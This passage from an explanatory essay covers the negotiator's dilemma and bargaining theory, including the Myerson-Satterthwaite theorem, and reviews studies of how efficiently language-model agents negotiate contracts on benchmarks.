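Good trades require some disclosure, but not full disclosure. To find the swap of a hat for the book and a ball, Ben has to learn that Ana would rather have the hat, and Ana has to learn that Ben would rather have the other two, but neither needs the other's exact numbers. Similarly, the landlord doesn't need to know that the tenant would pay as much as $2,000, only that she minds a longer lease less than he values it. A negotiator can often reveal the order of its priorities without revealing the worst deal it would accept, which is more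 dangerous to disclose.

Revealing priorities can be dangerous too. Once Ben says that the book is his favourite and that the hats are worthless to him, Ana can guess that he would rather take the book alone than get nothing. How much this helps her depends on whether he would accept that deal. If she expects him to turn down lopsided deals even when refusing leaves him worse off, she can use what she has learned less as leverage than to find a deal he likes.

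A party does not always have a reason to conceal, either. At (6, 10) Ben has every point he could get, so he cannot gain by hiding anything from an open Ana, although he won't know this until he hears what she wants. Silence doesn't protect him from a dishonest Ana either. He gets 4 points at both (9, 4) and (5, 4), so his silence would only lower Ana's score from 9 to 5. Concealment may still be the sensible policy for a player who faces many different opponents and can't tell them apart.

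Parties that conceal information from each other can still reach a good deal by learning from each other's offers or by bringing in a mediator who hears both sides privately. Program on Negotiation's *The Negotiator's Dilemma* notes that a mediator can also present one party's proposal as his own, which makes it harder for the other to take advantage. But the more elaborate the contract, the less likely the parties are to guess the best version.

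Another way round the dilemma is to make several offers at once, all equally good for the party that makes them. The Program on Negotiation gives the example of a manager who is hiring somebody and wants him in the office most of the week. She doesn't know whether he cares most about salary, remote work or the length of the contract. So she offers him three packages:

| Salary | Remote days a week | Contract |
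| --- | --- | --- |
| $100,000 | 1 | 3 years |
| $95,000 | 1 | 2 years |
| $90,000 | 2 | 1 year |

If he answers that he likes the middle package but the salary is too low, she learns that he cares more about money than about working from home, without having to state her own top priority.

Ana could do the same. Both hats and a ball are worth 7 points to her, and so are both hats and the book. If she offers Ben the choice, he lets her have the ball, since he would rather keep the book, and they reach (7, 8). That is one point short of the highest total, reached without Ana having to ask what he wants. But she could also offer two packages worth 8 points to her, both hats with two balls or both hats with a ball and the book, and Ben's choice would then lead to (8, 6). Ben picks the more efficient of the packages she offers, but she still decides how many points to claim.

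Leonardelli, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Multiple equivalent simultaneous offers (MESOs) reduce the negotiator dilemma*, compared this method with a single package offer in six experiments. People who made several offers got better outcomes for themselves, partly because recipients thought they were trying more sincerely to agree. Joint outcomes also rose, which Leonardelli and colleagues explain by saying that several packages are more likely than one to include a starting point that suits the recipient. But according to the Program on Negotiation's account of the experiments, recipients of several first offers gained slightly less than recipients of one, so the offerers' gain was larger than the increase in the joint outcome.

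The method also reveals some of the offerer's preferences. A candidate who takes the manager's packages at face value can see that she would pay $5,000 more in salary for a third year of contract, and he can use this when they haggle. The risk of exploitation is smaller than if she stated her priorities plainly, but it doesn't disappear.

### Threats, opening offers and delay

A threat can reduce the total even when nobody lies about their values. Suppose Ana says, and means, that she will end the talks unless she gets both hats and all three balls. If Ben gives in, she gets 9 points instead of 6. If he refuses, both get nothing. The threat raises her average score if he gives in more than two-thirds of the time. If he gives in three-quarters of the time, she averages 6.75 points, a gain of 0.75, but Ben's average falls from 10 to 3 and the average total falls from 16 to 9.75.

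Extreme opening offers carry a similar risk of impasse, and asking for the maximum on every issue also hides which issues matter most to the negotiator. If Ana opens by demanding the whole pool, Ben doesn't learn whether she prefers hats or balls. Demanding both hats would also favour her, but it would suggest that she prefers hats and so help them find the trade they need.

Bluffing can also slow negotiations down. *On creating and claiming value in negotiation* (Bac, 2001) models parties who can make either sincere offers, which create value, or misleading ones, which only claim it. Inspecting an offer takes effort, and because any offer might be misleading, the parties may reject every early proposal without inspecting it, including the sincere ones. The useful work then happens mostly near the deadline.

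Delay destroys value when a deal is worth less to the parties later. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) measured this loss with nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each of 9,840 negotiations, a buyer and a seller bargained over a quantity and a payment, and the buyer knew more about customer demand. The agents agreed 98.9 percent of the time, and their contracts captured 95.4 percent of the highest possible surplus, ignoring delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the game-theoretic solution, which is above one because private information causes some delay even between fully rational bargainers. With a penalty for each extra round, the delay destroyed 21 to 34 percent of the surplus, depending on how patient the parties were.

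The size of that loss depends on the penalty, which Liang and Xu describe as a stress test and not an estimate of the actual harm from delay. Software can exchange three offers in seconds, so in many purchases the parties would lose almost nothing by waiting. Some of the delay may also have been useful. The most capable models took 3.25 rounds and reached 98.9 percent efficiency, while the weakest took 2.75 rounds and reached 91.0 percent. Liang and Xu suggest that the most capable models were proposing and rejecting contracts to find better ones, while the weaker models settled early. The weaker models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, which the most capable models never did.

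### How much of the total current agents reach

The supply contract in Liang and Xu's game has only two terms, and each agent knows the other's payoff formula. Liu and colleagues' AgenticPay is harder because the agents bargain over several terms and neither side sees the other's weights. Its 160 tasks are split equally among four kinds of business and cover eight kinds of market, from one buyer and one seller to several of each. Liu and colleagues tested three proprietary models (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) and two open-weight models (Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct and InternVL3-38B), each as both buyer and seller.

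In each round, an agent privately estimates the other side's limit and plans a tactic, then sends a message and a complete proposed contract. The two sides reach a deal if their contracts match within 20 rounds.

Most negotiations reached an agreement quickly. Depending on the model, 0.6 to 8.2 percent ran out of time, and the average length was 3.2 to 6.6 rounds. But the contracts were poor. On average, they captured between 57 percent (InternVL3) and 67 percent (Gemini) of the maximum joint surplus.

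Liu and colleagues found a larger loss in a separate calculation that counts a negotiation as zero if it fails or leaves one side worse off than no deal. By this measure, the captured share ranges from 29 percent for InternVL3 to 54 percent for Gemini. Timeouts are too rare to account for the difference, which suggests that many agreements left one side worse off than walking away would have.

Most agreements were inefficient, and some of the efficient ones were unfair. Claude came within 5 percent of the maximum surplus in 21.2 percent of its agreements, the highest rate of the five models, but many of these were lopsided. GPT-5.4 came that close in only 14.5 percent. Liu and colleagues then counted the agreements that were also fair, meaning that the two sides' shares of the maximum surplus, multiplied together, came to at least 0.20. An equal split of the whole surplus scores 0.25, and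 a split of about 72 to 28 just passes. When agreements had to be both efficient and fair, the two models were nearly level, at 8.5 percent for Claude and 8.1 percent for GPT-5.4, and no model exceeded 8.9 percent.

The headline score in AgenticPay combines these failures. The maximum is 100, and Gemini had the highest average, 42.3. Most of the score comes from the product of the two sides' shares, with smaller bonuses for reaching a deal and a small deduction for each extra round. An immediate contract that achieves the full surplus but gives it all to one side scores only 20. The captured share of the surplus is therefore a better guide to how much value the agents missed, since a low headline score can also come from an uneven split.

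Selfishness alone can't explain the shortfall. The prompts describe the buyer as looking for a good deal and the seller as trying to maximise profit while being reasonable, so neither agent is told to maximise the joint total. But because price can move surplus in either direction between them, any one-to-one contract with a joint total below the maximum has an alternative that is better for both sides, which even two purely self-interested agents would want to find.

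Secrecy is a more plausible cause, and the test partly imposes it, because the prompts instruct each agent to keep its preferences confidential and never reveal its limit. An agent that follows these instructions can only hint at its priorities through its offers. Since every agent had the same instructions, we can't tell from the results how much of the loss would disappear if the agents could speak openly.

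In the larger markets, some of the loss may come from agents dealing with the wrong partner rather than from missed trades, because each deal is compared with the best contract available between any buyer and any seller. But even in the tasks with one buyer and one seller, Gemini captured only 58 percent when failed and loss-making outcomes are counted as zero.

Other models have done much better on an easier task. Zhu and colleagues had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer with several issues over up to six rounds, in an exercise adapted from a business-school course. Pairs of GPT-5 agents reached 96.0 percent of the maximum joint value, compared with 87.4 percent for 23 pairs of business students who had just taken a negotiation course. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80.0 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 75.4 percent, both significantly worse than the students. Adding software that tracked the other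 side's preferences and planned each round raised Claude's score to 90.3 percent and Gemini's to 86.0 percent, but barely changed GPT-5's.

Zhu and colleagues used the same scenario to screen out models that couldn't complete it properly, so the scores come from a favourable selection of models. Still, a loss of 33 to 43 percent is clearly not inevitable for language models. AgenticPay has no human players, so it's hard to say how much of its shortfall is due to weak agents and how much to hard tasks.

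### When agents know what the other side wants

Removing secrecy is one way to test whether it is to blame. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) does this with agents built on Qwen3-235B that bargain over a car. The contract has ten terms, including the price, the delivery date, the car's model, the warranty and the trade-in value of the buyer's old car. Each agent has random private weights on these terms. In some negotiations, one or both agents also receive a ranked list of the other side's priorities, with advice on how to exploit it, such as "Their CRITICAL items = YOUR leverage."

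If the dilemma works as Lax and Sebenius describe it, the agent with the list should gain at the other's expense. The table gives average utilities for 100 negotiations in each condition, on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is the party's ideal contract.

| Who has the other side's list | Buyer | Seller | Total | No deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
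| buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three times its margin of error, but the seller's loss is less than twice its own, so it is safer to conclude that the list didn't help the seller than that it did harm. Repeating the experiment with another model, DeepSeek-R1, gave almost the same gain for the buyer (0.070) and a smaller loss for the seller (0.016). At least for these agents, revealing priorities was much less risky than the dilemma implies.

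Ignorance of the other side's preferences was not the cause. Cosentino and colleagues used a language model to read the agents' written reasoning and check each belief about the other side against the true weights. By the middle of the negotiation, over 70 percent of the informed buyer's beliefs were correct. That figure partly reflects copying, because the buyer's prompt listed the other side's weights, but even agents without the list did better than chance.

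The informed agents used the information poorly. A good trader gives up something the other side wants in return for something it wants itself. For every turn in which an agent moved its offer toward the other side's supposed preference, Cosentino and colleagues checked whether the offer also improved the terms that mattered most to the agent itself. On average, the gain was close to zero or negative. When only one side had the list, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions.

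Sellers gave way more often than buyers. When the two sides wanted different options for the car's model, interior, warranty or service plan, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91 percent of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who gave way on the model or the interior didn't get a noticeably higher price in return, with a difference of under $1,000.

The prompts may have encouraged this. They told both agents to trade strategically and not to give things away for free, but also that any deal above their limit was better than none and that they should not "let perfect be the enemy of good". The buyer's higher score in every row doesn't prove that buyers bargained better. The two sides' permitted prices overlap only between $25,000 and $45,000. Within that range, the buyer's best price, $25,000, takes it 80 percent of the way to its ideal, while the seller's best price, $45,000, takes it only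 two-thirds of the way. If the ideal contract uses each side's full range, part of the seller's low score comes from the scale. Comparisons between rows don't have this problem.

In the 123 negotiations that ended with a sedan, the strongest predictor of the final price was the first price anyone named. The two were closely correlated, whereas the final price was only weakly related to how much either side cared about price. If the opening price determines the final price, it can lower the agents' joint utility as well as shift value between them. In AgenticPay a dollar counts equally for both sides, but in the car game price may matter a lot to one agent and very little to the other. A seller who cares mostly about price should then get a high price and concede on the other terms, but the agents miss that trade if the opening price decides the matter. However, the agents chose their own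 opening prices, so the correlation doesn't prove that a more extreme opening would have changed the final price.

Cosentino and colleagues also tried to force the agents to trade concessions. Before every offer, a template required each agent to name something to concede and something to demand in return. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15 percent down payment for a $7,000 trade-in. The seller then offered accessories if the trade-in went back to $5,000. Each proposal was a sensible exchange, but the seller's undid the buyer's. Among informed agents, the template didn't bring agreements measurably closer to Pareto-optimality, and failed negotiations rose from 13 to 20 percent.

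When each side had the other's ranking, the gap between their agreements and the best available ones shrank by about a third with either model. So secrecy accounts for some of the lost value in this game, but most of the gap remained. Part of what remained may be due to the rankings, which gave only rough priorities and no exact weights.

These gains cover only the negotiations that ended in a deal. In the template experiment, agents who didn't use the template averaged a total of 1.165 with information and 1.100 without. If failed negotiations count as zero, the order reverses, to 1.01 with information and 1.05 without. That reversal isn't reliable either, because the uninformed agents failed 5 percent of the time here and 13 percent in the earlier experiment, under what appear to be the same conditions. With 100 negotiations per condition, it is unclear whether the information raised the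 total once failures are included.

### Similar totals from different behaviour

Even a reliable total may not show how the parties reached it. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), people, language models and a statistical program played the same trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, and chips of other colours have private values between 10 cents and a dollar. On each turn, one player offers chips of one colour for chips of another, and the other two accept or decline. The 216 human participants kept what they earned.

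The program, a Bayesian agent, keeps a list of values that the other players might have and makes the offer with the highest expected gain for itself. After each acceptance or refusal, it removes the values that don't fit that response. The table shows the players' total gain as a fraction of the highest total that would leave nobody worse off than at the start.

| Chip colours | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Bayesian agents |
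| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.73 |

People and GPT-4o had statistically indistinguishable totals in all three versions, but they traded differently. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, and many said afterwards that they had tried to be fair. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, up to five for one, and many of their proposals gained them almost nothing or lost them money. The other players nearly always accepted. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that GPT-4o bargains like a person, then be surprised by how much it gives away to a tougher opponent.

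The Bayesian agents claimed most aggressively, asking for more chips than they gave, and the others often refused. Yet they produced the highest totals, which seems to contradict the idea that claiming reduces joint value. The rules of the game explain most of this. A refusal does little harm, because the players keep their chips and can trade again later. It also helps the other agents work out what the refusing player values and make better offers. And since these agents accept only trades that benefit them, every completed trade creates value, however unevenly they split it. Ana's threat to walk away from Ben has none of these advantages, because a refusal there ends the game.

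GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are models from 2024. The players could only make offers, with no conversation in which to explain or misrepresent what they wanted. Each game also had only one kind of player, so Qian and colleagues did not test a language model against the Bayesian program. A language model that offers five chips for one would presumably do badly against it.

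## What private information costs

Better agents would recover some of the value that these agents miss, but perhaps not all of it, because even two perfectly rational bargainers can lose part of the surplus when each has private information about what a deal is worth. A sale in which price is the only issue shows why.

Suppose Aruna is selling her house to Mohan again, but neither knows the other's limit. Her lowest acceptable price, *c*, and his highest, *v*, are each equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, where 1 might stand for £100,000. A sale creates a joint gain of *v* − *c*, so it is worthwhile only if *v* is greater than *c*. Mohan submits a sealed bid and Aruna a sealed asking price. If the bid is at least as high as the asking price, they trade at the midpoint, and otherwise she keeps the house. If both submit their true limits, they make every worthwhile trade and no others.

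### The temptation to bid low

Suppose Mohan's value is 0.8 and Aruna honestly asks for her cost. If he bids *b*, they trade whenever her cost is below *b*, which has probability *b*. Her cost in those cases averages *b*/2, so the price averages 3*b*/4. His expected gain is therefore

*b*(0.8 − 3*b*/4)

This is highest when *b* is about 0.53, two-thirds of his value.

| Mohan's bid | Chance of trade | Mohan's gain | Aruna's gain | Joint gain |
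| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 (honest) | 80% | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.320 |
| 0.53 | 53% | 0.213 | 0.071 | 0.284 |

If Aruna's cost is 0.4, the low bid cuts the price from 0.6 to about 0.47, which only moves money from her to the buyer. If her cost is 0.6, the low bid prevents a sale that would have earned each of them 0.1.

Bidding his true value is never Mohan's best choice here. If he bids slightly less, he saves money on every trade that still happens and loses only the trades where Aruna's cost is just below his value, from which he would have gained almost nothing. As he lowers his bid further, he starts to lose trades that would have gained him more, and once the bid reaches two-thirds of his value, further cuts lose him more than they save.

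### When both sides shade their offers

Aruna has the same reason to ask for more than her cost. Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analysed sealed offers of this kind by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone. For Aruna and Mohan, one can find such a pair by assuming that each offer rises in a straight line with the person's limit:

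1. Call Aruna's lowest possible ask *p*. If Mohan bids *b*, the asks he can meet are spread evenly between *p* and *b*, so the price averages (3*b* + *p*)/4. His chance of trading is proportional to *b* − *p*. He therefore chooses *b* to maximise (*b* − *p*)(*v* − (3*b* + *p*)/4), which gives *b* = 2*v*/3 + *p*/3.
2. Call Mohan's highest possible bid *h*. The same reasoning gives Aruna a best ask of 2*c*/3 + *h*/3.
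3. Her lowest ask comes when *c* = 0, so *p* = *h*/3. His highest bid comes when *v* = 1, so *h* = 2/3 + *p*/3. Together these give *p* = 1/4 and *h* = 3/4.
4. Mohan therefore bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and Aruna asks 2*c*/3 + 1/4. His bid reaches her ask only if *v* − *c* is at least 1/4.

Mohan, whose value is 0.8, now bids about 0.62. If Aruna's cost is 0.4, she asks about 0.52 and they trade at 0.57. If her cost is 0.6, she asks 0.65, so they don't trade and miss a joint gain of 0.2.

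The average loss depends on how the difference *d* = *v* − *c* is distributed. The probability density of a positive *d* is 1 − *d*, so small differences are more common than large ones. Two honest traders would trade whenever *d* is positive, and their average joint gain would be the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. Aruna and Mohan trade only when *d* is at least 1/4, so their average joint gain is the same integral from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64, or 84 percent as much. They miss 44 percent of the worthwhile trades but only 16 percent of the value, because the trades they miss are the ones with the smallest gains.

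Averaged over all possible values and costs, the gains are:

| | Mohan | Aruna | Joint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both honest | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| Mohan shades, Aruna honest | 0.111 | 0.037 | 0.148 |
| Both shade, in equilibrium | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.141 |

So the negotiator's dilemma arises even when price is the only issue.

The linear equilibrium is not the only one. In another, Mohan always bids 0 and Aruna always asks 1, so they never trade, yet neither can gain by changing alone. The linear equilibrium is better, but it holds only if the parties can commit to walking away from a gain they both know about. Each offer reveals the limit behind it, so once the envelopes are open, both can see whether they have missed a worthwhile sale. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) puts the chance of missing one at 7/32. If the parties expected to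 reopen the talks, they would bid differently.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

One might hope that a cleverer procedure, with more rounds or a good mediator, would recover the missing 16 percent. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that none can in this example, and that in a much wider class of cases no procedure recovers the whole surplus. Their theorem concerns one seller and one buyer who bargain over a single object, care about their expected gains in money, and meet these conditions:

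- **Overlapping private values.** Each party knows only its own value. The two values are independent, each can fall anywhere in some interval, and the intervals overlap, so it is uncertain whether a trade is worthwhile.
- **Voluntary participation.** A party that already knows its own value never expects to lose by taking part.
- **No outside subsidy.** Whatever the buyer pays goes to the seller, and nobody else adds money.
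- **Equilibrium play.** Each party does the best it can for itself, given how the other behaves.

Under these conditions, no set of bargaining rules makes trade happen whenever, and only when, the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

Myerson and Satterthwaite use the revelation principle to prove a result about every possible set of bargaining rules. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a mediator could ask both parties for their true values and then make the moves they would have made. Neither party would gain by lying to the mediator, because a lie would help only if the party's original strategy had not been its best. So it is enough to study procedures in which honest reporting is an equilibrium. A mediator who replicates Aruna and Mohan's equilibrium, for example, would receive honest reports but refuse any trade with a joint gain below 1/4.

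The rest of the proof works out how much the parties must gain to be honest. Suppose a procedure always leads to trade when *v* exceeds *c*. A buyer with a value of 0.7 then trades 70 percent of the time. A buyer with a value of 0.8 could pretend that his is 0.7. He would trade as often as the first buyer and pay the same, but the house would be worth 0.1 more to him each time he traded, so he would gain 0.07 more on average. To keep him from pretending, the procedure must let him gain at least 0.07 more than the first buyer when he is honest.

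Adding up these differences in tiny steps from zero shows that a buyer with value *v* must expect to gain at least *v*²/2. For Mohan, whose value is 0.8, that minimum is 0.32. An honest bid under the midpoint rule gets him only half as much, which is why he shades his bid. But 0.32 is also the entire joint gain that he and Aruna can expect at his value, so giving him that much would leave nothing for her.

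Averaged over all buyers, the required gain is 1/6. The same argument for sellers gives another 1/6. Honest and fully efficient trade would therefore have to give the two parties 1/3 between them, but trade creates only 1/6. An outsider would have to supply the other 1/6.

Ausubel and colleagues describe a procedure that uses such a subsidy. Whenever *v* is greater than *c*, Mohan pays Aruna's cost and Aruna receives Mohan's value. Mohan's report of his value affects whether they trade but not what he pays, so he cannot gain by understating it. Likewise, Aruna cannot gain by overstating her cost. Each gains the full *v* − *c*, and the outsider covers the difference between the two payments. The outsider can't recover the money with an entry fee, because a buyer whose value is close to zero would refuse to pay one, and every other buyer could claim to have a value that low.

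An outsider who wants to make money has the opposite effect. Myerson and Satterthwaite also worked out what a broker would do if the two parties could trade only through him. In the uniform example, he maximises his profit by allowing a sale only when *v* − *c* is at least 1/2. This halves the total gain to 1/12, of which the broker keeps half.

A much simpler way to remove the incentive to lie is to fix the price in advance. If each party can only accept or reject a price of 1/2, neither gains by misrepresenting its value. They trade a quarter of the time, with an average gain of 1/2 per trade, so their expected gain is 1/8. This is 75 percent of the maximum, only nine percentage points less than the best possible procedure achieves. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that a suitable fixed price can always achieve at least half of the possible gains,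 provided that the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

### Where the theorem does not apply

The theorem depends on uncertainty about whether a trade would benefit both sides. If Aruna's cost is certainly below £55,000 and Mohan's value is certainly above £65,000, they can fix the price at £60,000 and always trade, however little else they know about each other. The same holds if they are unsure only about how patient the other side is.

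The impossibility result also requires values to be spread over whole intervals. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example where the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3. Trade is worthwhile only when the cost is 1 and the value is 3, so a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. Adding a small chance of intermediate values makes full efficiency impossible again.

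Competition shrinks the loss quickly. Ausubel and colleagues report that in markets with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, the amount by which traders misstate their values falls in inverse proportion to the number on each side, and the inefficiency falls in inverse proportion to the square of that number. Going from ten buyers and ten sellers to a hundred of each would cut the inefficiency about a hundredfold. A trader in a large market has little influence on the price, so lying mostly risks missing a trade.

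How ownership is divided also matters. Suppose two people own a house jointly and one is to buy the other out. Neither knows in advance whether they will be the buyer or the seller, so their temptations to overstate and understate the house's value partly cancel out. If their values are uniformly distributed, an efficient buyout is possible as long as neither owns more than about 79 percent.

The assumption about money also fails when people would pay more for the object if they were richer. Garratt and Pycia (2014) show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that efficient trade is possible in this case if people's utilities do not depend too strongly on their private information.

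Contracts with several terms need a more general test. Ausubel and colleagues give one for cases where the parties can pay each other and each party's private information reduces to a single number. For two parties, the test compares the average joint gain with the average gains available to the least eager type on each side. In the house sale, neither a buyer with value 0 nor a seller with cost 1 can ever gain anything, so the test fails. If a lease would benefit even the least eager tenant and landlord, both would pay something to take part, and those payments can fund the rewards for honesty. Efficiency is therefore often easier to reach when the parties know that some deal is worth making and are unsure only of its best terms. Ana and Ben's game has no money, so the test does not directly apply to it.

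### Delay with and without private information

If both sides know everything, theory predicts that they will agree at once. In Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie of size 1, and the other accepts or refuses each time. In the most familiar version, the pie loses value with every refusal.

Suppose the pie loses 10 percent of its value each time a player refuses an offer, and call the proposer's share *x*. A player who refuses becomes the next proposer and gets *x* one round later, which is worth 0.9*x* now. The current proposer therefore offers 0.9*x*, and the other accepts. Since the shares add up to 1, *x* = 1/1.9, or about 0.53. The players agree in the first round, but the possibility of delay determines how they divide the pie. Rubinstein also proved that if each round instead costs each player a fixed amount,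 and the first proposer's cost is even slightly lower, the first proposer gets the whole pie.

Some language models divide the surplus roughly as this theory predicts. When Deng and colleagues told each Gemini agent the other's limit, the seller kept about the same share of the surplus as its cost varied. The seller also gained from making the first offer, and agents described in the prompt as busy behaved as if they lost more by waiting. These results concern the price, though, not whether the agents agreed immediately.

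Private information gives rational parties a reason to wait. A buyer who says the house is worth little to him may be lying, but refusing a decent offer is more convincing, since a buyer who values the house highly loses more by waiting. Ausubel and colleagues point out that the impossibility result extends to bargaining over time if both sides discount the future at the same rate. Waiting until a deal has lost a fifth of its value is as bad for the parties as a one-in-five chance of no deal.

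However, delay doesn't prove that information is private. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) extends Rubinstein's model with a game that the parties play while they disagree, as when a union decides whether to strike or keep working. Even when both sides know everything, such a model can have several equilibria, some with delay.

### Language-model agents against a rational benchmark

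Liang and Xu provide a way to separate the delay that private information causes from the delay that agents add. In their supply-chain game, a supplier makes goods for 30 each and sells them at a negotiated price to a shop, which resells them for 60 each. The shop knows whether average demand is 80 units or 40, but the supplier knows only that the two are equally likely.

If the shop makes the first offer in the theoretical solution, the quantity it asks for reveals its demand and the two sides agree immediately. If the supplier goes first, it makes an offer that only a high-demand shop accepts. A low-demand shop refuses and makes a counteroffer, which the supplier accepts in the second round. The agents took much longer in both cases:

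| First offer | Rounds, theory | Rounds, agents | Surplus after delay, theory | Surplus after delay, agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shop | 1.00 | 2.97 | 100% | 66.7% |
| Supplier | 1.50 | 2.99 | 92.9% | 65.8% |

Overall, the theoretical bargainers keep 96.4 percent of the surplus, while the agents keep 66.2 percent. So under the experiment's penalties for delay, private information accounts for a loss of less than 4 percent of the surplus, and the agents lose about 30 percentage points more. The agents also take about three rounds regardless of who goes first, although theory predicts a delay only when the supplier goes first.

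Only one side has private information in this game, and both sides know that some contract is worth signing, so this loss is not the one that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved unavoidable. The agents agreed 98.9 percent of the time, slightly less often than rational bargainers, who would always agree.

The agents' opening offers explain some of the delay. Shops that went first asked for an average of 77.8 units when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low, close to what the theory predicts. Suppliers that went first proposed an average of 60.5 units, about halfway between the two levels of demand, which suits neither kind of shop. The offer the theory predicts would have helped suppliers tell high-demand shops from low-demand ones.

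Before any penalty for delay, the agents lost only 4.6 percent of the surplus. Nearly two-thirds of this loss came from poor contract terms, about a quarter from failed negotiations, and the rest from contracts that lost money for one side. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B produced most of these loss-making contracts, at rates of 36.2 and 20.0 percent. They were the only two models tested that do not reason at length before answering. Liang and Xu place Gemini 2.5 Flash in the same low tier, but it does reason at length, and its rate was 2.9 percent.

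A contract like this can leave the joint total high while one principal loses money. It also violates the theorem's condition of voluntary participation, since a rational party would have refused to sign. Liang and Xu recommend software that checks each side's profit before a weaker model can accept. In most of the cases they examined, the shop had agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn, which a simple calculation would catch.

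### Better rules and automatic checks

Software can also enforce the bargaining procedure itself. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) propose doing this on top of Agent2Agent, Google's standard for messages between AI agents, which doesn't make the resulting deals efficient or discourage lying. They add a required format for each kind of offer and a program that checks every message before passing it on. The program blocks a message that breaks a firm rule, such as an offer made after the deadline. It flags but lets through a message that only looks like a mistake, such as an offer that is worse for its sender than the last.

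They tested the idea with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout. Two agents divided 100 units each of two goods. One agent valued a unit of the first good at 2 and a unit of the second at 1, and the other agent's values were the reverse. The maximum total is 400, reached when each agent takes all of the good it prefers. Splitting both goods evenly gives 300, or 75 percent of the maximum. The table shows the average share of the maximum total over 30 trials, with failures counted as zero.

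| | Free conversation | Required format | Format and checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 76% | 78% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71% | 84% | 83% |

The format helped both models. The checks barely changed the average but made the results less variable. Part of the improvement may be an artefact of scoring. Albayaydh and Zhao read the three free conversations that their program had counted as failures for Llama 3.1 and found real agreements in two of them. Even with the format and the checks, Llama 3.1 did little better than an even split.

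A separate test used an auction in which agents do best by bidding their true value. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid, so an agent's bid determined whether it won but not what it paid. Three agents valued the item at 40, 65 and 90. With Llama 4 Scout, the winning bid was exactly 90 in all 30 trials. With Llama 3.1, it was exactly 90 only once and ranged from 75 to 100, though the agent that valued the item most still won every time.

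Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that a mechanism that rewards honesty does not guarantee that language models will behave honestly. But Llama 3.1's bids look more like imprecision than strategy, because they were sometimes too high and on average within one point of the true value. Deviating from the true value also cost the bidder nothing, since any winning bid above 65 led to the same price.

An auction like this can produce honest bids and an efficient outcome because the seller has no private value to misstate. If the seller also has a secret minimum price, the problem from the house sale returns. Message checks don't solve it. They can confirm that a bid has the right form, or that nobody changed it after submission, but not that it matches what the item is worth to the bidder's principal.

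### Whether honest agents escape the theorem

If Aruna's and Mohan's agents told each other the truth and split the difference, they would get the full 1/6. This would not contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite, who assume that each side does the best it can for itself. Honest agents in this game don't do that, because either could gain by shading its offer.

An agent's assigned objective might make it honest. If Mohan's agent puts a weight of λ on Aruna's gain and her agent is honest, his agent's best bid is 2*v*/(3 − λ). With a value of 0.8, it bids 0.53 when λ = 0, 0.64 when λ = 1/2, and the honest 0.8 only when λ = 1. Partial concern for the other side reduces the shading but doesn't end it. At λ = 1, the agent no longer cares about the price and has nothing to gain from misstating the value. Some models start to share their values openly after cooperative training.

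But Mohan chooses his agent, and his own utility still depends on the price. If both agents are honest and Mohan replaces his with a self-interested one, his average gain rises by a third, from 1/12 to 1/9, and Aruna's falls by more than half. The conflict of interest has moved from the negotiation to the choice of agent. Honesty can last if the principals commit to honest agents in advance, or if they deal with each other often enough that they would lose more from a reputation for lying than they would gain by lying.

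Existing tests don't show whether language-model agents are honest when honesty would lower their own payoff. The shops in Liang and Xu's game revealed their demand in their opening offers, but in theory, self-interested shops should do this too. Deng and colleagues found that agents who didn't know each other's limits traded about 92 percent of the time, compared with a theoretical ceiling of about 74 percent from related models. The agents may have been less selfish than the theory assumes, but the comparison can't establish this, because Deng and colleagues acknowledge that no existing model fits their setting exactly, and the 92 percent doesn't account for value lost to delay.

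If Aruna and Mohan could verify each other's limits instead of relying on honesty, perhaps from documents or through an auditor they both trust, their information would no longer be private and the theorem would not apply, however selfish they were. But if only one side proves its limit, that side can lose out. If Aruna proves that her cost is 0.4 and Mohan can make a final offer, he will offer just over 0.4 whenever the house is worth more than that to him. They will make every worthwhile trade, but he will keep almost all of the gain.

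## Telling an agent to be tough or kind

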